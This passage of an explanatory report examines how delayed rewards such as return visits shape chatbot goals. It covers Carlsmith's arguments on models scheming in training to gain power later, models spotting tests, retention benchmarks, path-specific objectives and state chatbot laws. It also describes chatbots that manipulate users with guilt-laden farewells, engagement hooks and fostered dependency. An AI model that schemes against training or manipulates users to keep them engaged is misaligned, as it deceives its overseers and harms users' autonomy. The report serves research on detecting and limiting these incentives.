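A longer window gives a policy more later events to gain from, but the policy can exploit them only if it can affect them. A chatbot that forgets each conversation can influence next week only through what it tells the user today. Reply B, which offers to settle the last paragraph tomorrow, shows that this can be enough. A system that keeps notes, works in the background or returns to the same files has many more ways to influence later events.

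*No Reset* (2026) tested whether rewarding later effects helps such a system. It trained agents on sequences of tasks in which the conversation history and the environment carried over from one task to the next. One version received credit for how both the current task and later ones went. An otherwise identical version received credit only for the current task, so nothing directly rewarded it for leaving things in a useful state for later tasks.

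The version with credit for later tasks kept improving after the version with credit only for the current task levelled off, even when the researchers compared them on current-task reward alone. It also scored higher on all three evaluations with sequences of unfamiliar tasks. This is good evidence that a longer horizon can improve performance where actions have lasting effects, and a commercial reason to expect more training of this kind.

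But the comparison is only of scores. Tidying up after each task would raise an agent's score whether the agent does it because it foresees the next task or because it has learned to finish tasks that way.

### From a week to no limit

A chatbot's goal of getting the user to return within seven days extends beyond the interaction, but it is bounded because nothing after the seventh day affects whether it is met. The goal of keeping the user for as long as possible is unbounded. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with goals that extend past the incentivized episode, because they could lead a model to scheme, meaning to perform well in training in order to gain power later. If the incentivized episode lasts seven days, the seven-day goal falls within it.

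Carlsmith describes two ways a model could acquire such longer-term goals. In the first, a model might acquire one without any thought of gaming its training, because goals don't obviously come with time limits. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may still care whether someone solves it after the five minutes are up. Similarly, "bring the user back" might be easier to learn than "bring the user back by next Monday".

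Carlsmith adds that a model may measure time in units other than days, such as words exchanged or steps taken. Two messages sent a week apart could then be adjacent from the model's side. He thinks this makes goals more likely to extend past the end of the episode, because confining them to it would require a limit in calendar time. A model might also start with a mix of impulses and, after reflection, settle on goals with no time limit. He is wary of relying on this last possibility, because many reflective people still focus on the short term.

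However, training penalizes such goals whenever they reduce reward. For example, if the maths model spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem this century, it gets a bad score.

Suppose one reply brings back 55% of users within a week, few of whom stay for a year, and another brings back 45%, most of whom stay. A model with a seven-day goal would choose the first. A model with an unbounded goal would choose the second, and its seven-day return rate would be ten percentage points lower. If such conflicts arise in one conversation in twenty, the average difference is half a point. They may be rare, since Sigerson and colleagues' participants thought that reversals between short-run and long-run results were uncommon. If so, training on return visits would do little to remove an unbounded goal once a model had one.

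Such a goal could even spread because it tends to occur alongside traits that earn reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread in a population, closely matched how traits changed in language models during reinforcement learning. If the models that best predict how a user's week will go also tend to care about how the user's year goes, rewarding accurate predictions could also make that longer-term concern more common.

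Developers could deliberately create conflicts by offering a model more of what it wants later in exchange for less reward now, then penalizing it when it accepts. Carlsmith expects this to work best before a model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with an unbounded goal might decline the offer to protect the goal.

The second source is training itself. A model with a long-term goal might realize that it has to score well to avoid modification, and so might outscore a model with a flawed short-term goal. Training could then favour the long-term goal because of the effort it motivates. But training proceeds by tiny adjustments, each of which normally has to improve the reward, and stretching a chatbot's concern from seven days to eight probably wouldn't. Carlsmith compares creating a long-term goal this way to slightly altering the synapses of someone who mostly wants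 to spend time with their family to make them devoted to the far future. He doesn't rule it out, because people have poor intuitions about what small steps can achieve, as with the evolution of the eye.

### Do longer windows make unbounded goals more likely?

Lengthening the window from a week to a month wouldn't directly push a model to care about anything beyond the month. In Carlsmith's words, "a month is still different from, for example, a trillion years", and the basic argument against expecting longer-term goals applies equally to an episode of five minutes and one of a year. He still thinks longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on them would have more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and would predict them better, which could help it pursue a goal with no time limit. He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model used to caring about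 a month is more likely to start caring about consequences at any distance in time.

He sees a further risk when developers reward a model based on forecasts of distant results, as companies do with surrogate indices, because the episode's length then no longer limits how far ahead the model might look. The forecasts are also cruder than the results would be. A supervisor might correctly judge that a plan will make the company successful in three years without knowing whether it will also do a lot of harm. Similarly, a forecast of six-month retention might not distinguish a chatbot that keeps people by being useful from one that does so by making them dependent, so training could instill either aim.

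### An experiment that could decide

None of the studies above varies the delay of a reward and then measures goals. In such a study, changing the length of the outcome window would have to change which actions earn the most reward, because delivering the same reward later would produce the same updates.

Researchers could simulate users who respond to different tactics after different intervals. An offer to continue tomorrow might bring them back the next day, a weekend plan after five days, and a monthly review after four weeks. The researchers would then train copies of one language model with reward windows of one, seven and 30 days, keeping the rewards similar in size and noisiness. Each conversation would show the date so that the models could learn about calendar time if that helped. Two more copies, one with no further training and one trained only on immediate satisfaction, would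 show how much the model had already learned to look ahead from human writing.

The researchers would then stop training and offer each copy new ways to bring users back, such as booking a follow-up on any date, at the price of a slightly worse answer now. For the copy with the seven-day window, the possibilities would look roughly like this:

| What the model learned | New tactic that works on day 3 | New tactic that works on day 20 | After it comes to believe that returns no longer earn reward |
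|---|---|---|---|
| Habits | Ignores it | Ignores it | No change |
| Goal of a return within the week | Uses it | Ignores it | No change |
| Goal of a return at any time | Uses it | Uses it | No change |
| Seeking reward, with knowledge of the window | Uses it | Ignores it | Stops using either |

Real models would probably fall between the rows. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that seeking reward is one of several motivations that do equally well in training, and that AI systems probably won't end up with a clear-cut version of any of them. Comparing the copies would still be informative. If the date after which a model stops making sacrifices for user returns moves with its training window, delayed rewards instill bounded goals. If the seven-day copy sacrifices as much for a return on day 20 as for one on day 3, and the two control copies don't, its goal extends beyond the window.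 Finding neither result in a small model trained on one kind of conversation would be weak evidence against such goals, because the arguments for them depend on capable models and varied training.

The last column would need the fine-tuning method that Højmark and colleagues used, with two copies of the model trained on opposing documents. Telling the model in a prompt what earns reward might fail, because they found that models sometimes recognized such a set-up as a test. They also found that one model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it expected the real graders to reward that choice.

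## How can the horizon of a delayed reward be measured and limited?

A company can work out from its own records how long a period a model's training rewards, but finding out how far ahead the model's goals reach would take an experiment.

### An audit of the training pipeline

The company first lists every signal that can change the model, including rewards, data used to retrain a predictor, and test results used to decide releases. For each signal, it records the latest event that could still alter it, with time measured from the model's reply.

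A diagram with arrows from causes to effects makes omissions easier to spot. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses an earlier theorem about such diagrams: a system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. For the audit, a later event matters if a chain leads from the reply, through the event, to a training update or a release decision.

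Suppose an assistant is trained on thumbs-up ratings and on scores from a reward model that reads the transcript and predicts satisfaction. Every month, the company retrains the reward model on a survey it sends two weeks after each conversation. It also compares candidate versions of the assistant on D7 retention before a release.

| Signal | What it changes | Latest event that counts |
|---|---|---|
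| Thumbs-up ratings, collected every Sunday | Weights | Up to six days after the reply |
| Current satisfaction score | Weights | End of the conversation |
| Survey answers | Next month's satisfaction scores | Day 14, or later if the user answers late |
| D7 retention | Which model users get | Day 7 |
| Subscription renewals | How much each reward counts, reviewed quarterly | About three months |

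Most people press thumbs-up within seconds, but this company also lets them rate old conversations, so someone who gets an interview on Friday can go back and give Monday's cover letter a thumbs-up.

The satisfaction model needs two rows because its score depends only on the transcript, while its retraining depends on the survey. A reply on 1 March can affect a survey answer on 15 March, which enters the retraining on 1 April and influences updates throughout April. The horizon is still 14 days because later events can't change the user's answer.

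The last row is the easiest to miss because no program reads the renewal figures. But managers look at them when they decide how much weight to give each reward.

An audit of this kind finds the latest event that counts, but not how much it counts. To measure that for releases, the company could review the past year's decisions and count how many would have gone the other way without the retention figure. For the survey, it could shuffle the answers among similar conversations, retrain on the shuffled data and compare the new chatbot with the one trained on the real answers. Shuffling breaks the link between a reply and what the user later said about it, so if the two chatbots behave alike, the survey had little effect.

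### Testing for attempts to retain users

Outsiders rarely see a company's training records, but they can test its chatbot. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including one it calls user retention. A reply counts as user retention if the chatbot tries to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is. The prompts for this category invite such replies. In one, a person who has had a rough day and has nobody to talk to asks for a friend. Across 14 models from 2024 and earlier, the behaviour appeared in 77% of replies to these prompts, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

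The critic who compared A/B testing to evolution considers this a poor measure of whether a model is trying to retain users. A kind answer to a lonely person may count against a chatbot even though the person asked for it, while reply B, with its offer to finish the cover letter tomorrow, would pass. The critic lists other behaviours that could keep users around:

- asking a follow-up question when the user already has a full answer
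- avoiding "I don't know", in case the user tries another model
- recommending a paid upgrade when a competitor offers the same feature free
- teaching less in each session, so that the user comes back more often

The upgrade would make a particularly good test, because researchers could set up a case where they know the free alternative exists.

Later tests come closer to what the critic wanted. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) has a separate label for replies that prolong an interaction beyond what the user needed to know, such as by asking follow-up questions. Language models generated its 368 prompts from themes in Reddit posts about AI companionship. All four models tested encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries. But the prompts are still written as if by people seeking a relationship, so the results can't show how a model treats someone who wants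 help with a practical task, such as making a spreadsheet.

A goodbye gives a clearer test because the user has said they want to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o chat with popular companion apps for four exchanges and then say goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app replied with a tactic to keep the user chatting, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye. The effect was driven by curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

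The same replies also made people more inclined to stop using the app. A reward for session length would favour these replies, while a reward for return visits might discourage them if people did stop. In this case, measuring the reward over a longer window could make the chatbot less manipulative.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for "engagement hooks", which it defines as any tactic that extends a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Hooks are one of nine behaviours it checks for, using 969 opening messages that ChatGPT users wrote or that models adapted from real conversations. Across all nine behaviours, the violation rate fell from 67.3% for Grok-3 to 13.8% for Grok-4.7, released 19 months later. The rate was 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6% for Claude Opus 5.5.

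The measure of hooks is less reliable than those totals suggest. When the researchers reworded messages without changing their meaning, the verdict on hooks flipped in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other behaviour. People agreed with one another about hooks 95% of the time. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with people 82.5% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 57.5% of the time, little better than chance. The definition also combines longer conversations, return visits and dependency, so a score can't show which of the three a model encourages. The researchers left out notifications and support for time limits because a single reply can't reveal them.

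*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) combines criteria from 26 benchmarks in multi-turn conversations, where a simulated user can press the model to test whether a failure persists. This could reveal tactics for keeping users engaged that appear only after a few exchanges, but it can't measure whether users return the following week.

None of these tests can show why a model behaves as it does. A chatbot might ask needless questions because its maker rewarded return visits, because raters liked the questions, or because such questions were common in its original training data. A developer could narrow down the cause by running the same prompts on the model before and after adding the delayed reward.

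### Shorter windows and evaluation without training

If the invented company stopped accepting ratings when each conversation ended, and stopped using the survey, the renewals and the retention test, nothing that happened the next day could count in a reply's favor. But training would also ignore benefits that take time to appear, as the benefits of demoting tabloid-like videos did at YouTube.

There is little direct evidence that shortening the reward window helps. MONA is a method that trains on an overseer's advance approval. In the grid world used to test it, agents given ordinary training cheated more often as the horizon grew. None of the chatbot studies described so far trained the same model with two different windows. A short window also does nothing to discourage flattery, because flattery can earn a thumbs-up immediately.

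A company could instead keep the delayed outcome but use it only to evaluate models. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimizing language models for users' well-being, suggests asking willing users to complete follow-up surveys days or weeks later. Researchers would use the answers for evaluation first, and for training only after validating them. Using the answers only for evaluation prevents late events from changing the model's weights, but it slows improvement because developers can use the answers to reject a bad model but not to train a better one.

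If the evaluation decides which model to release, though, it becomes an outer loop, and how much this matters depends on the release rule. Suppose a company has ten candidate models whose retention scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If it releases the one with the highest score, the expected gain over the average is about 1.5σ. If it instead rules out only candidates in the bottom tenth of the distribution and chooses among the rest for reasons unrelated to retention, the expected gain is about 0.2σ. Using retention only as a veto would therefore reduce the selection pressure by almost 90%, while still ruling out a model that drove people away.

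### Frozen predictors and quality thresholds

A frozen predictor that reads only the transcript also stops later events from changing the reward, but it becomes less accurate as users change. If it learned from return visits, it may still score guilt-inducing sign-offs highly. Ratings that users gave before they left would be a safer target, although training on those can reward flattery. Even a predictor that is accurate before an assistant is trained against it can reward the wrong behaviour, as Meta's heart predictor did with needless goodbyes.

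A quality threshold limits how far the system can lower quality to gain engagement, but it doesn't shorten the window. In the cover-letter example, satisfaction is 0.90 for the finished letter and 0.80 for reply B. With equal weights on satisfaction and return, B earns the higher reward, 0.675 to 0.65. If return counts only for replies with satisfaction of at least 0.85, B's reward falls to 0.40 and the finished letter's is higher. With a threshold of 0.75, both replies pass and B's reward is higher again. Training can still lower quality as far as the threshold, so a low threshold offers little protection.

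The best evidence for thresholds comes from Google's recommender, which significantly increased satisfying engagement only when it used a threshold. Kaon uses a softer gate on its rewards for time, but hasn't reported testing the gate on its own.

Kaon also tries to detect when a conversation has ended naturally, because the user said goodbye, reached a goal or finished the story, and doesn't penalize the chatbot for those endings. This removes one reason to keep a user who has finished. But the chatbot is still rewarded when the user comes back, so it can benefit from giving them an unfinished plot to return to.

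### Path-specific objectives

A company may want to reward return visits caused by good work but not those caused by dependence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose a way to separate the two. They call part of the world "delicate" if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs. For a chatbot that helps with cover letters, the delicate part might be the user's belief that they can't write a letter alone.

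The causal diagram for this chatbot has three routes:

reply → quality of the letter → return

reply → reliance on the chatbot → return

reply → quality of the letter → reliance on the chatbot → return

The company approves only the first route. For each reply, it asks how likely the user would be to return if the letter were as good as this reply made it, but reliance were whatever it would have been after some default reply. In symbols, the reward for reply a is

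R(a) = Y(q(a), z(ā))

where Y is the probability of return, q is the quality of the letter, z is reliance and ā is the default reply.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Y = 0.20 + 0.20q + 0.30z, and that reliance after the default reply is 0.2.

| Reply | Quality | Reliance | Actual return rate | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches the user to write the next letter alone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 41% | 44% |
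| Leaves the user feeling unable to write one | 0.8 | 0.6 | 54% | 42% |

An ordinary reward for returns is 13 points higher for the second reply than for the first. The path-specific reward is two points higher for the first, because it counts only the effect of the letter's quality.

A path-specific objective gives the chatbot no reason to make users either more or less reliant, but doesn't stop it from doing so by accident. A penalty on changing people's preferences would instead discourage the chatbot from changing their reliance in either direction.

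The researchers illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short route is worth 10 points and the long route is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person stayed put, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route. A chatbot trained this way might likewise not make users dependent on it, but still adapt to users who already were.

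They also tested the idea on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where they treated readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the site as an approved route. They changed the score the outer loop used to choose which recommenders to copy, so the method can apply to selection as well as training. They estimated how interests would have developed by default in three ways: simulating random recommendations, applying a simple rule for how tastes drift, and holding interests at their starting values.

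All three slowed the drift in readers' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Simulating random recommendations worked slightly better than the other two. Context swapping, which moves recommenders between copies of the site, eventually led to more drift than no intervention.

Interests still shifted under the path-specific objective, and even when recommendations were random, because the simulation makes readers like whatever they see. Removing an incentive is enough only if the system's ordinary behaviour is harmless. The researchers allowed the system to earn reward through loyalty, and as they intended, the method made no appreciable difference to how fast loyalty changed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method can restrain a system from bringing people back.

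The method is harder to use on real people. The quality of the letter affects, both directly and through reliance, whether a person returns. No experiment can give someone one reply and the reliance that a different reply would have produced, so a company would need a trustworthy simulation or strong assumptions about cause and effect. It would also have to measure reliance and make what the researchers describe as a complicated ethical decision about which kinds of loyalty it considers legitimate.

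### Legal limits

US restrictions on engagement have mostly come through state laws on companion chatbots. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with such laws by mid-2026. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, focuses on disclosures and safety protocols, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 go further and take effect on 1 January 2027.

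Washington's law comes closest to addressing return visits. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* (2026) lists the techniques the law bars, which include prompting a minor to return for emotional support or companionship, excessive praise, and mimicking a romantic partnership. As introduced, the bill (Washington State Legislature, *HB 2225*) would have prohibited such techniques outright. The later wording that Mayer Brown (2026) quotes requires companies to "implement reasonable measures" against them.

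Oregon's law covers the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains that when a minor wants to end a conversation, the chatbot must not send a message that simulates emotional distress. Oregon also requires periodic reminders to take a break. Its rules apply when a company has reason to believe that a user is a minor, even if it isn't certain.

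Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, describes Oregon and Washington as expanding regulation into "engagement optimization and design". However, the provisions described here concern what a chatbot says and how the product works, and don't directly prohibit a company from using return visits as a reward or to choose between models. They wouldn't prevent a company from training its chatbot to offer to finish a user's cover letter tomorrow, even if the user is a minor, because that offer isn't emotional support.

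Washington's requirement that companies take reasonable measures might apply indirectly to training. If a company trained its chatbot with a reward for return visits by minors, and the chatbot learned to ask them to come back for comfort, a regulator could argue that using this reward violated the requirement. That argument would be new, and the company could answer that it filtered out such messages before minors saw them.

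The European Union's AI Act covers more than companion chatbots and minors. According to Kran and colleagues, it prohibits manipulative techniques that push people into unwanted behaviour or impair their autonomy and free choice. This law, too, targets the manipulation rather than the reward, so a company could reward return visits as long as the chatbot didn't learn prohibited ways of getting them. Regulators can look for prohibited techniques in transcripts, but they would need the company's training and release records to enforce a rule against the reward itself.
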